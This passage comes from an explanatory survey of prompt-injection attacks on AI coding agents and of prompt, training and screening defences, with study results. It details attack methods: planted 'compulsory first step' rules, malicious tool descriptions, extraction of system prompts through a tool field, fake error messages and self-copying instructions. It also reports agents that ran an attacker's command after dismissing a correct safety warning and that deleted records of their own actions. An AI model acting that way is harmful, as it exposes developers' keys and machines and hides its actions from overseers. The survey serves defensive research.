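The researchers varied the wording for 20 of the tasks in Cursor's automatic mode. With the standard text, 15 succeeded. When they removed only the mention of debugging, 17 succeeded, and when they removed only the label that made the task a compulsory first step, none did. The label seems to have mattered far more than the debugging excuse.

The developer's request made little difference to whether the attacks worked. For each of five different requests, between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded. One of these requests was to rewrite the README file, and it didn't mention the rules file. Cursor loads the rules file anyway, so a developer can't avoid the attack by wording the request carefully.

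These success rates are less surprising given that a rules file exists to give the agent instructions. An agent that ignored compulsory steps in the file would also ignore the team's own rules.

Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that doesn't need the agent's terminal. They changed the planted text so that the agent would write the harmful command into a program file. The developer would trigger the command later by running the program, a routine step that needs no approval from the agent's software. In 277 of 314 tests on the Django project, the file contained the harmful pattern. The tests checked only the file's contents, so they don't show that every command would have worked.

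### Tool descriptions and tool results

Xie and colleagues tested the two routes through tools on six agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. They assumed the developer had connected the agent to a tool the attacker controls. The developer never had to ask for that tool, and the request in every test was only for a maze game.

#### Reading the agent's instructions first

The attacker first runs a copy of the same agent on their own computer and connects it to a tool whose input form includes a field for the agent's system prompt. Models often refuse a direct request to reveal their system prompt, but many filled in this field as they would any other required field.

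In simulated agents, the text obtained this way closely matched the meaning of published copies of the system prompts, with similarity scores of 0.89 to 0.96 out of 1. No other method averaged above 0.70 on any agent. This method also recovered the most complete text for 18 of 25 combinations of real agent and model. A team that writes a rule into a system prompt should therefore assume an attacker can read it and plan around it.

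#### Two planted texts that work together

The attacker then writes two texts using the agent's own tool names and formatting. The first is the tool's description, in which the attacker claims that the agent must call this tool before doing anything else. The second is the result the agent receives when it makes that call. It contains an instruction to finish the supposed setup by running a command that downloads and starts the attacker's program.

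An attempt counted as successful if the agent called its command tool with the attacker's command. The researchers ran up to ten attempts for each combination of agent and model. On the older agent versions, the attack worked at least twice in ten attempts on every combination, and often every time. Putting everything into the description worked much less well. An attack adapted from the older benchmark AgentDojo never worked on these versions, so testing with that attack alone would have missed the vulnerability.

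#### Which part of the product improved

The researchers ran some of the study's newer versions, apparently from spring 2026, with the same older models, which makes a comparison possible. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | Model | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
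| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Since the models are the same in each row, the improvement in Claude Code and Cursor must come from the agent's software or changes on the vendor's servers. Xie and colleagues explain that both agents now show the model only the names of tools at first. The attacker's tool description doesn't reach the model, so nothing prompts the model to call the tool.

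Some newer models also resisted the attack. In the newer version of Cline, which does not hide the descriptions, the attack never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7, worked twice in ten attempts on GPT-5.5, and worked every time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Xie and colleagues conclude that hiding the descriptions is decisive and that agents that don't hide them remain exposed whatever the model. Their results for the two Claude models contradict the second claim, although zero successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of about one in four. The tests also don't show what happens when the developer needs the attacker's tool and the agent calls it for that reason.

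#### Rules and warnings inside the agent

The leaked system prompts of Cline and Trae forbid running commands from outside sources unless the user confirms them, while Cursor's has no such rule. Xie and colleagues credit the rule with the attack's lower success rates on Cline and Trae. With GPT-5, the attack worked in only two of ten attempts on these agents, compared with nine on Cursor. With the other models the agents shared, the difference was at most two attempts. The rule may have helped GPT-5 resist the attack, but the products differ in many other ways.

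In one case involving an older version of Claude Code, a small second model inspected the attacker's command, correctly flagged it as unsafe and passed this verdict to the main model. The main model was already treating the command as part of setup, and it dismissed the warning as a false alarm and ran the command. The verdict could influence the main model but couldn't block the command, because it was only more text in the main model's context.

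### Error messages from someone else's service

In *CARI*, published in October 2026, Fu, Wu and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker controls a service that the developer's program has to use, such as a backend run by another team. The developer doesn't need to install anything from the attacker. When the agent tests the program and a request fails, the service returns an error message with a false explanation and a harmful "repair" step.

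The people who run a backend are entitled to report what is wrong with it, and an agent needs their error messages to debug. But they have no right to decide what happens to the developer's keys or files. When the agent turns their diagnosis into a command on the developer's machine, it can give them that control.

The researchers built a small to-do application in four programming languages and wrote ten attacks, including stealing an access key, installing an unapproved package and changing file permissions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. For key theft, the exact fake key had to reach the attacker's test address.

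Attacks on five models running on mini-swe-agent, a simple research agent, succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). The success rate was lowest against GPT-5.4-mini (86.3%) and highest against Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.0%). None of the five was its company's strongest model by October 2026, and attacks may succeed less often against those that were.

#### Results on Codex and Claude Code

The attacks worked less often on finished products than on the research agent. With GPT-5.4-mini, they succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex, compared with 84.7% on the research agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded in 58.7% of trials on Claude Code, compared with 98.0% on the research agent.

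The averages combine very different results for different attacks. Codex and Claude Code both deleted the record of their own actions in every trial and nearly always installed the unapproved package, but neither ever changed the file permissions or added the attacker's login key. Fu and colleagues then reworded three of the blocked attacks, replacing explicit commands with general descriptions of the same action. The success rate for adding the login key rose from 0% to 33.3% on Codex and 40.0% on Claude Code, and the other two attacks also worked far more often. The agents had therefore resisted the original attacks partly by recognising suspicious wording.

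The rate for Claude Code is higher than the zero that Xie and colleagues found for a newer version running the same model. Much of the difference comes from the route the planted instructions took. Claude Code kept the attacker's tool description away from the model, but it can't withhold an error message that the model needs for its task. A zero on one route is therefore little evidence of how the agent will perform on another.

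#### The same text in three places

To test how much the route matters, the researchers placed the same text in a help document, a log file or the service's live reply. They told the agent to look at that source each time, so the text always reached the model.

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Help document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log file | 35.6% | 57.8% |
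| Live reply | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Both models were far more likely to follow planted text when it arrived as a direct response to something they had just done. The messages used the same wording in all three conditions, describing a test that had just failed and a way to recover. That wording makes sense as a reply to a failed request but looks odd in a help document, where a different text might have worked better. The rules-file attacks in AIShellJack show that planted text in a static file can be effective when it suits the file.

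#### Attacks that continue after the first command

One of the ten attacks makes the agent waste tokens without taking any forbidden action. In a planted error message, the attacker tells the agent that the next 99 attempts will probably fail and that it must keep going. Each attempt is an ordinary test run, so a filter for dangerous commands would allow it. A normal task used about 6,000 tokens on average, while successful attacks with 100 attempts used about 12 million. The research agent had no step limit, and a simple one would prevent most of this waste.

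In another experiment, the planted instruction told the agent to copy that instruction into a new test file. A second agent, which shared no memory with the first, then ran the file, followed the instruction and made another copy for the next agent. This continued through all five planned rounds with each of the three models the researchers tested. The first agent received the instruction from the attacker's service, and each later agent found it in a file the previous agent had written.

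### A dependency that writes the rules

NVIDIA demonstrated an attack on Codex that starts with a compromised dependency, an outside code library that the project relies on and that an attacker has altered. The dependency writes an AGENTS.md file containing the attacker's instructions. Teams use this file to set constraints for Codex, so Codex reads the planted text as the developer's own rules.

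OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk that a compromised dependency already poses. This is a strong argument, because a malicious library that can write files can usually do other damage without an agent's help. The file could still matter because it can influence code that the agent writes later, which reaches reviewers as the developer's own work, and because it may remain after someone has removed the library. Neither effect makes the initial compromise more likely. The demonstration gives teams that rely on a rules file a reason to control who and what can change it, as they would for any other security setting.

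In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack that starts from a clean repository, so inspecting the files before opening the project gives the developer little protection. The attack by Fu and colleagues is similar in that the harmful text isn't on the developer's machine until the service replies.

### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

All the success rates so far come from researchers attacking their own test machines. They show that an attack can work, but not how often criminals try it. Similarly, the vulnerability numbers given to disclosed flaws in Copilot, Cursor and other editors record that a weakness existed, whether or not anyone exploited it.

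The evidence that people publish malicious skills is firmer. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public registries in early 2026. Liu and colleagues (2026) report that 13.4% had critical security problems, such as code that steals passwords or installs a backdoor. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

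The scan examined which skills were available, not how many developers installed these skills or lost anything. The 13.4% counts skills with a critical problem, which can result from an author's carelessness, so it isn't the share confirmed to be malicious. If a skill also contains conventional malware, the attacker doesn't depend entirely on the model following instructions.

Real damage also doesn't prove that an injection occurred. Liu and colleagues cite complaints on Cursor's forum that the editor had tried to delete everything on a user's computer. They say this happened during normal use, so it is the kind of failure that the overeager-agent benchmarks measure.

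### What the review of 78 studies adds

In a January 2026 review, Maloyan and Namiot report that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences, and that most of 18 defences stop less than half of such attacks. They did not repeat any experiments. Their numbers come mainly from the benchmark MCPSecBench, a report called *IDEsaster* that lists more than 30 vulnerabilities in code editors, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

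The review's summary reports 85% as a success rate against defences, but its results section reports it as the share of MCPSecBench's attack types that compromised at least one platform. These two measures can differ greatly. If ten attack types were each tried on three platforms and each worked on only one, all ten would have compromised at least one platform, but only a third of the combinations of attack type and platform would have succeeded.

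To show how often attacks succeed against defences, the review gives a table of six detection systems with bypass rates between 78% and 93%. The rates average about 86%, but two of the six are below 85%. The claim that most defences stop less than half of adaptive attacks also depends mainly on Nasr and colleagues, who tested only some of the defences the review describes. For several of the others, the review reports only weaker tests, in which the defences did much better. The review gives totals of 18 defences and 42 attack techniques in its summary, but 12 and 31 in its introduction.

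AIShellJack's success rates ranged from 41% to 84% across different editors, models and projects, and sending data out had the lowest success rate of all the attack categories. The review wrongly presents this as a range across attack goals, with sending data out the most successful at 84%. It also reports that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, but it rates only five platforms, and no number out of five gives 73%.

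The review is more useful as a map of attack routes than as a source of statistics. Its figures can't be combined with those of the newer studies either, because each counts something different:

| Source | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | The editor runs at least part of the intended command | 41–84% |
| Xie and colleagues | The agent calls its command tool with the attacker's command | 0–100%, by agent and model |
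| Fu and colleagues | The agent completes the harmful action | 94.8% on a research agent; 61.3% and 58.7% on products |
| Maloyan and Namiot, from MCPSecBench | An attack type works on at least one platform | Over 85% |

Even under one definition, the first three results should not be averaged, because the attacks relied on different kinds of access. Liu and colleagues planted a compulsory step in a file the agent was supposed to obey, Xie and colleagues needed the developer to connect a malicious tool, and Fu and colleagues needed control of a service the project already used. A team whose developers write all their own rules files but depend on several outside services should give Fu and colleagues' result much more weight than Liu and colleagues'.

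## Teaching the model to tell instructions from data, by prompt and by training

If a model could reliably tell instructions from data, the comment in the tutorial's helper file would be harmless, because the model would treat it as part of the file and write the query the way the team wants. A developer can work towards this by adding text to the prompt, and the company that builds the model can do so through training.

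### Reminders, marks and repetition

The simplest prompt method is a reminder in the system prompt to ignore any instructions found in files, web pages or tool results. In the password-reset example, the reminder helps only if the model recognises the planted comment as an instruction, and a comment about how to write a query could easily pass for an ordinary note on the code. The model can't ignore every comment either, because many contain information it needs.

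Spotlighting shows the model which text came from outside:

1. The assistant's software identifies the outside text, here the copied helper file.
2. It puts markers around this text, or changes the text throughout, for example by inserting an unusual character between the words.
3. It adds a sentence to the system prompt explaining that marked text is material to work with and never an instruction.

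An attacker who knows the markers could write a closing marker into the comment, so that the rest seems to lie outside the marked region. Changing the whole text makes this harder. With either version, the software has to know which text to mark, but the tutorial's file looks like any other once the developer has saved it in the project. Microsoft uses spotlighting together with hardened system prompts, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

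Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the model reads the request last. This may help against planted text that draws the model away from its task, such as a command to upload the developer's access keys. It probably does less against the comment about the query, because the model can follow that comment and still write the requested password-reset route. To counter the comment, the team would also have to repeat its rule about parameterised queries.

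*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an agent does office work such as sending messages and making payments, while attackers try to redirect it by planting text in its tool results. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The adaptive column gives the average across six kinds of attack.

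| Defence | Static attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 60.8% |

Sandwiching halved the attacks' success rate with almost no downside, and did the same on the other model, Llama-3.1-8B. Spotlighting helped only a little. But the adaptive attacks were a fairly mild test. They succeeded in only about a third of cases against the undefended model, even though the researchers had chosen cases in which that model was already vulnerable. Small models also fail at many ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the model couldn't carry them out.

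### What a determined search achieves

Nasr and colleagues put much more effort into breaking the same two defences, spotlighting and sandwiching. In their tests, AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

The search starts with several candidate texts, plants each one in the agent's input and scores how close the agent comes to the attacker's goal. A language model then rewrites the most successful candidates, and the program tests the new versions in the same way. The attacker only needs to be able to try many texts and see what happens, without access to the model's internals. The researchers allowed a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

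One successful attack text that they print presents the attacker's action as a prerequisite for the user's request. Sandwiching offers little protection against this, since a model that concentrates on the user's task will also try to complete the task's prerequisites. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues removed the label "compulsory first step" from their rules-file attacks, every attack they tried failed.

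In an online competition, more than 500 people also produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. Without the number of attempts, these counts don't show which defence is stronger. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automatic search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one participant succeeded in every case.

It is not entirely clear which form of spotlighting these results cover, because Nasr and colleagues describe it as marking the trusted text, while He and colleagues describe it as changing the untrusted text. The high success rate against sandwiching, which has no such ambiguity, suggests that either form of spotlighting would have failed. AgentDojo has no programming projects, so the 95% success rate doesn't carry over directly to a coding agent. It does show that the 1% measured with fixed attacks was almost useless as a guide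 to what a determined attacker could do.

### Guarding a secret for thousands of attempts

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested prompt-based defences against a persistent user. They put three invented secrets, such as a login token, into a chatbot's system prompt. A second model tried to extract them with ten messages per round, keeping the most successful and rewriting them for the next. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off. The researchers compared nine configurations, including one with no defence, in more than 20,000 attacks.

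Each secret scored 0.30, and the chatbot's name and fragments of its instructions scored less. A defence counted as broken at 0.90, the score for all three secrets. The table gives the approximate number of attacks needed to reach that score.

| Defence | Attacks until it broke |
|---|---|
| Filter on the user's messages | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 490 |
| Markers around the user's messages | 840 |
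| Written order of priority for instructions | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 2,770 |

The scores stayed low for a long time, while the attacker got nothing or a few harmless phrases, and then jumped when one message extracted nearly everything. A tester who had stopped after 250 attacks would have seen only partial leaks from all five defences. The order of the last two means little, because luck could easily account for a difference of 300 attempts.

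In several of the successful messages, the attacker asked for a script that compared or checked prompts, so the chatbot needed its own prompt as input. A rule against revealing the prompt is apparently easier to get round when revealing it looks like part of a normal coding task.

Deep and colleagues tested five defences that relied on the model, and each broke on its own. When they combined the five, only 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted anything, and the highest score was 0.10, too low for even one secret. These layers of prompt text and input filtering therefore protected all three secrets for almost twice as many attacks as the best single defence. The researchers conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but the combination did much better than that suggests, although it might have failed later.

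The only defence with no recorded leaks in these tests was an output filter, a program that blocks any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. It was tested against 15,000 attacks, half of them with the other defences also switched on. This is partly because of the scoring, which also searched for exact copies of the secrets. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the reply could have passed the filter and been scored as no leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for this kind of testing, and they recommend those tools in the paper.

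Keeping a secret is very similar to following a rule against writing passwords into source files, because a program can search for a known password in both cases. It is less like following the rule about parameterised queries, because a model can write an unsafe query in too many ways for a list of forbidden strings to cover. The attacker's position also differs, since the user in this experiment saw every reply and could try again thousands of times, whereas the tutorial's author plants one comment and may never learn what happened.

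### Training on an order of priority

Prompt methods rely on the model to apply a distinction between instructions and data that it may not have learned well. Training changes the model's weights so that it applies the distinction more consistently.

The ranked roles in Codex's input are based on the instruction hierarchy, for which Wallace and colleagues described a training method in 2024. The model trains on examples in which texts of different rank conflict, and it is rewarded for following the higher-ranking text. Deep and colleagues' "order of priority" was only a paragraph in a prompt, so its failure after 2,470 attacks is not evidence about a model trained this way.

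Such training doesn't make a model immune. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites RL-Hammer, a 2025 attack in which researchers trained one model by trial and error to write planted text for attacking another. The attack worked against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which both had built-in instruction hierarchies.

#### StruQ and SecAlign

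StruQ and SecAlign train the model to ignore instructions in the data part of its input. StruQ separates the instruction part from the data part with reserved markers. Its training examples include data with planted instructions, and the correct answer always ignores them. For the reset route, the rules and the request would go into the instruction part and the helper file into the data part.

SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same poisoned input, where one answer does the user's task and the other follows the planted instructions. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do. MetaSecAlign is a later version.

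Nasr and colleagues attacked both lines of work. A trained attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case they tried, usually by imitating a system message inside the data. The attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase, so the result shows that StruQ failed to separate instructions from data, but not that the model would do something harmful. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the adaptive search raised this to 96%.

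He et al. attribute such failures to the narrow range of attacks used in training. They added attacks from RL-Hammer to a small model's training, but RL-Hammer kept repeating two successful formulas. The trained model resisted those formulas, yet the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

#### Checking each action against the user's task

He and colleagues designed a method called RETA to avoid both problems. The model checks whether its own next action follows from the user's request, rather than whether a text looks like an attack. An attacker can't change that request, however often they reword the planted text.

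Training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model writes planted texts and is rewarded when one works on an unprotected copy of the target. It receives a further reward when the text uses a strategy that earlier attacks don't cover, so rewording an old attack earns little. To judge whether a strategy is new, another model summarises each attack's strategy, and a program updates a catalogue of the basic strategies found so far.

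In the second stage, the target model practises on the successful attacks. Training rewards it for three things:

- It does not carry out the attacker's task.
- It completes the user's task.
- Before each action, it writes out its reasoning, names any text that tries to redirect it and justifies the action from the user's request alone.

RETA reduced the average success rate of six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B from 32.1% to 2.92%, while MetaSecAlign reduced it to 12.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 14.2% without a defence, 3.75% with RETA and 5.00% with MetaSecAlign. Each attack ran on 40 cases, so the last two figures amount to 9 and 12 successes out of 240, a very small difference. The hardest attack, a genetic search modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues, succeeded in 57.5% of cases against the Qwen model without a defence and 7.5% with RETA.

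RETA also completed fewer user tasks than MetaSecAlign on Qwen3-4B under adaptive attack (55.8% compared with 69.2%). With RETA, the model sometimes refused to use any information from a tool result, even when the user's task depended on it. In some of the successful attacks, the model correctly wrote that the planted text was untrusted and then carried out the attacker's action anyway, much as Claude Code dismissed a correct safety warning in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

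The attacking model practised only on an unprotected target, so it never learned to exploit RETA's own weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues argue, based on earlier work on image recognition, that training gives lasting protection only if the attacker keeps adapting to the defender during training. GPT-Red, a 2026 method described by Kurakin and colleagues, is closer to this because it improves the defender through self-play with the attacking model.

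For the password-reset route, RETA's check would probably work better against a planted instruction to upload access keys than against one to build the query unsafely. Uploading keys clearly doesn't follow from a request for a reset route. Writing the route does, but the request doesn't specify how to build the query, so the model could justify the unsafe version unless it also checked its action against the rules file.

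#### Matching the model's internal state

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, apply training to the numbers inside the model rather than to its answers. They use pairs of inputs, a clean one and a copy with a planted instruction. Just before the model starts to answer, both inputs end with the same few markers, usually about six tokens. Training makes the model's internal state at those tokens the same for both inputs, by minimising

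$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_{\theta}(p_{\text{wrapped}})[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_{0}}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\right\rVert^{2}.$$

Here h is the model's state at layer ℓ for token t, a list of numbers. The original model, θ₀, stays fixed and reads the clean input, p-clean, while the model in training, θ, reads the poisoned input, p-wrapped. The loss is the squared distance between the two models' states, summed over all layers and shared tokens and averaged over the training pairs. If it fell to zero, the model in training would begin its answer in the same state as if nobody had planted anything in the input. A second term applies the same penalty to harmless inputs, to limit the damage to ordinary work.

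The older alternative trains the model to reproduce the answer it would have given to the clean input. For a model that reasons at length before answering, this means training on thousands of tokens per example, whereas activation training uses only the tokens that the clean and altered inputs share.

To test both methods, Shah and colleagues trained a small attacking model against each protected model. The attacker wrote eight planted texts per case, and an attack counted as successful if any of them made the answer begin with a set word. Attacks on the undefended models succeeded nearly every time. On GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate fell to 57.4% with answer training and 37.0% with activation training. One of the tests with fixed attacks reversed that ranking, with 4.4% for answer training and 29.6% for activation training, so a team relying on it would have chosen the defence that did worse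 against the trained attacker. Activation training also did better on the other models except Phi-4-reasoning, but on Gemma-4-E4B neither method resisted the trained attacker.

Each of these tests had one message and one answer, with no tools and no files to edit. Applying the method to code would also require choosing the clean input carefully, because a model trained to behave as if the helper file had no comments would ignore the useful ones too.

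### Sixteen agents against one model

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested much newer models. By autumn 2026, the fixed attacks people wrote for a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools to carry out a request, and planted text in the last tool result. The attacker's goal was to get the agent to make an unrelated tool call with exact values. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a set of blood-pressure readings. They chose goals that were usually harmless in themselves because a model may reject a harmful action only because it recognises the harm, which would hide that it had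 treated the planted text as an instruction.

The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 texts on the target, for a total of 320. The agents saw how close each text had come to the goal, shared notes within their team and consulted a list of the best texts so far. They couldn't see the target's reasoning. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt when Google's strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, ran the swarm.

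| Target | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Argon was far more robust than the other six models, but a swarm running on Argon itself still broke it in a third of the scenarios. The attacker's strength mattered almost as much as the target's. Swarms running on other models broke Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 queries. Argon was a better attacker partly because it made the unwanted tool call look like something the user's task depended on, the same approach that defeated sandwiching a year earlier.

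The figures come from a severe test of the model alone. Google had turned off its other defences against injection, and a scenario counted as broken after a single success. Few of the tools were related to programming. In a smaller experiment with Google's defences on, a swarm running on GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. That experiment had a weaker attacker, fewer queries and mostly harmful goals, so it doesn't show how much the extra defences contributed.

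The harmless goals make the results less relevant to key theft, which a model is more likely to recognise as an attack. The results may be more relevant to the comment in the tutorial's file, because an unsafe query also looks like ordinary work.

### The developers' own figures

Model companies publish injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's cards include tests in coding environments. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reproduces the figures for two of its models without added safeguards:

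| Model | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with or without extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The zero for Opus 4.6 applies only to the coding test. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 card, reported that when the same model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, and in 57.1% with safeguards switched on. A company that used the coding result to judge an agent with access to a browser or desktop would badly underestimate the risk.

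Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate in coding of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. An adaptive attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than the older Opus 4.6, so either the test became harder or the newer model was less resistant. It is also unclear from the summary whether the percentages count attempts or scenarios. If they count attempts, the attacker could have succeeded at least once in many more than 0.41% of scenarios.

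Comparisons between companies are easier to find for agents in general. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the Opus 5 card for a Gray Swan benchmark that gave the attacker up to 15 attempts. The attacks succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for OpenAI's smaller models, Terra and Luna, were 30.4% and 43.9%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark and reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

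Opus 5.5, which followed in September 2026, shows that a model can improve against planted text without getting better at refusing malicious requests from its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported, but is also more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In agent tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

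A company chose to publish each of these results about its own product, and the Gray Swan comparison appears in the model card of the top-ranked model. An outside firm's benchmark is still better evidence than a private test. None of the figures given here for OpenAI, Google or Meta models comes from a coding test, and the gap between Opus 4.6's results in coding and screen use is a good reason not to assume that the models would rank the same way in coding.

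### How much training can promise

The case for training has become much stronger since 2025. The rate of successful attacks on Claude in the coding test fell from 17.5% to zero between one version and the next. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 3% of swarm attacks and Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87%, although Argon is also a larger model. Attack text copied from public collections now rarely works on the best models. Such training has clearly made attacks harder and more expensive, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as its purpose.

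The argument against relying on training is that nobody knows where the remaining failures are. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove that no attack exists. The near-zero rates of 2025 lasted until somebody tried a better search, and Argon's perfect record against a weaker swarm ended when Argon itself ran the attack. The next generation of models will presumably be better at attacking as well as at resisting attacks. Training also doesn't change the design that David C described, in which the model predicts its output from all the tokens together. Schneier holds that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, though he agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The AI Now Institute goes further and advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code, which would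 rule out most coding agents as people now use them.

Which case matters more to a team depends largely on how often an attacker can try. The tutorial's author can't test 320 versions of the comment on the same developer, but he can buy access to the same assistant, test them on his own computer, as Xie and colleagues did, and plant only the version that worked. These tests would be less useful if the developer's project contained different files and rules, though Del Orbe and colleagues found that planted text often transferred even between models.

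The tests of newer models also leave out the attack in the password-reset example. Kurakin and colleagues count unrelated tool calls, which a well-trained model can learn to reject because the user never asked for them. That reason for rejection doesn't apply to the unsafe query, which would be part of the reset route the developer requested.

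## Screening what the model reads and what it writes

Training may not stop the tutorial's comment from influencing the model, so a team can also use separate software to screen what the model reads and writes. An input screen checks the helper file before the model reads it and blocks the file or removes the comment. An output screen checks the finished reset route and rejects it if the query is unsafe. The model can't ignore a screen the way it can ignore a line in its prompt, but a screen can still block something safe or let something dangerous through.

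Screening what the model reads can prevent harmful commands as well as insecure code. A scan of the finished code comes too late if the agent has already uploaded the developer's keys, but it can catch an unsafe query whatever the cause, including a bad pattern the model copied from an older route.

### Why code is hard to clean

Blocking the whole helper file would also take away functions the model needs, so it is usually better to remove only the suspicious part. How much damage this does depends on the part:

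- **Comments** have no effect on the running program, so deleting them is fairly safe, although the model loses any useful explanation they contained.
- **Strings** are pieces of text the program uses. The helper file's database commands are strings, and if a screen replaces one with a placeholder, the model can't see which table holds the accounts.
- **Identifiers** are the names of functions and variables. An attacker can use a misleading name to influence the model, but a screen that changes the name has to change it everywhere, including in files it hasn't seen.
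- **Decoy code** is valid code that attracts the model's attention but does little in the program. A screen can remove it safely only after establishing that nothing runs it.

*CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by cleaning only the copy that the model reads and leaving the repository's files unchanged. By default, it keeps the syntax valid but doesn't guarantee that the cleaned code behaves the same way. A stricter mode renames identifiers consistently and removes decoy blocks only if an analysis shows that the program can't reach them.

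Cleaning a copy works well when the model only answers a question about the code. It could cause problems when an agent edits files, because the text the agent has read no longer matches the text on disk, and it could write a placeholder into the real program.

### How CodeSentinel looks for planted text

CodeSentinel, published in June 2026, uses a parser called Tree-sitter to turn code into a syntax tree, in which every comment, string, identifier and block is a separate node. It can then judge a one-line comment by itself. In a score for the whole file, hundreds of ordinary lines would hide the comment's effect.

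Three layers of checks follow, starting with the cheapest. Once a layer flags a node, the remaining layers skip it.

#### Known patterns and unused code

The first layer searches for phrases meant to override instructions, invisible characters, unusual punctuation and very long unbroken strings. To find decoys, it scores each block by multiplying how strongly the block is likely to attract the model by how disconnected it is from the main program. This layer would probably let the tutorial's comment through, because the comment is ordinary English about a query.

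#### Token likelihood

The next layer uses a small local model, the surrogate, to measure how surprising each token is:

$$r_i = -\log q(z_i \mid z_{<i}).$$

Here q is the probability that the surrogate gave to token z_i after reading everything before it. An unlikely token has a high value. Attackers who use a search program to optimise their text often produce odd sequences of characters, which stand out.

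CodeSentinel averages only the most surprising tokens in a node, so that a long harmless passage can't dilute a short planted one. The share of tokens it averages depends on the node's type, its length and how evenly the surprise is spread. It also looks for the most surprising short run of tokens and for sudden jumps in surprise between neighbouring tokens. Normal surprise levels differ between comments and strings, so it compares each node with clean nodes of the same type.

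#### Changing a node and watching the prediction

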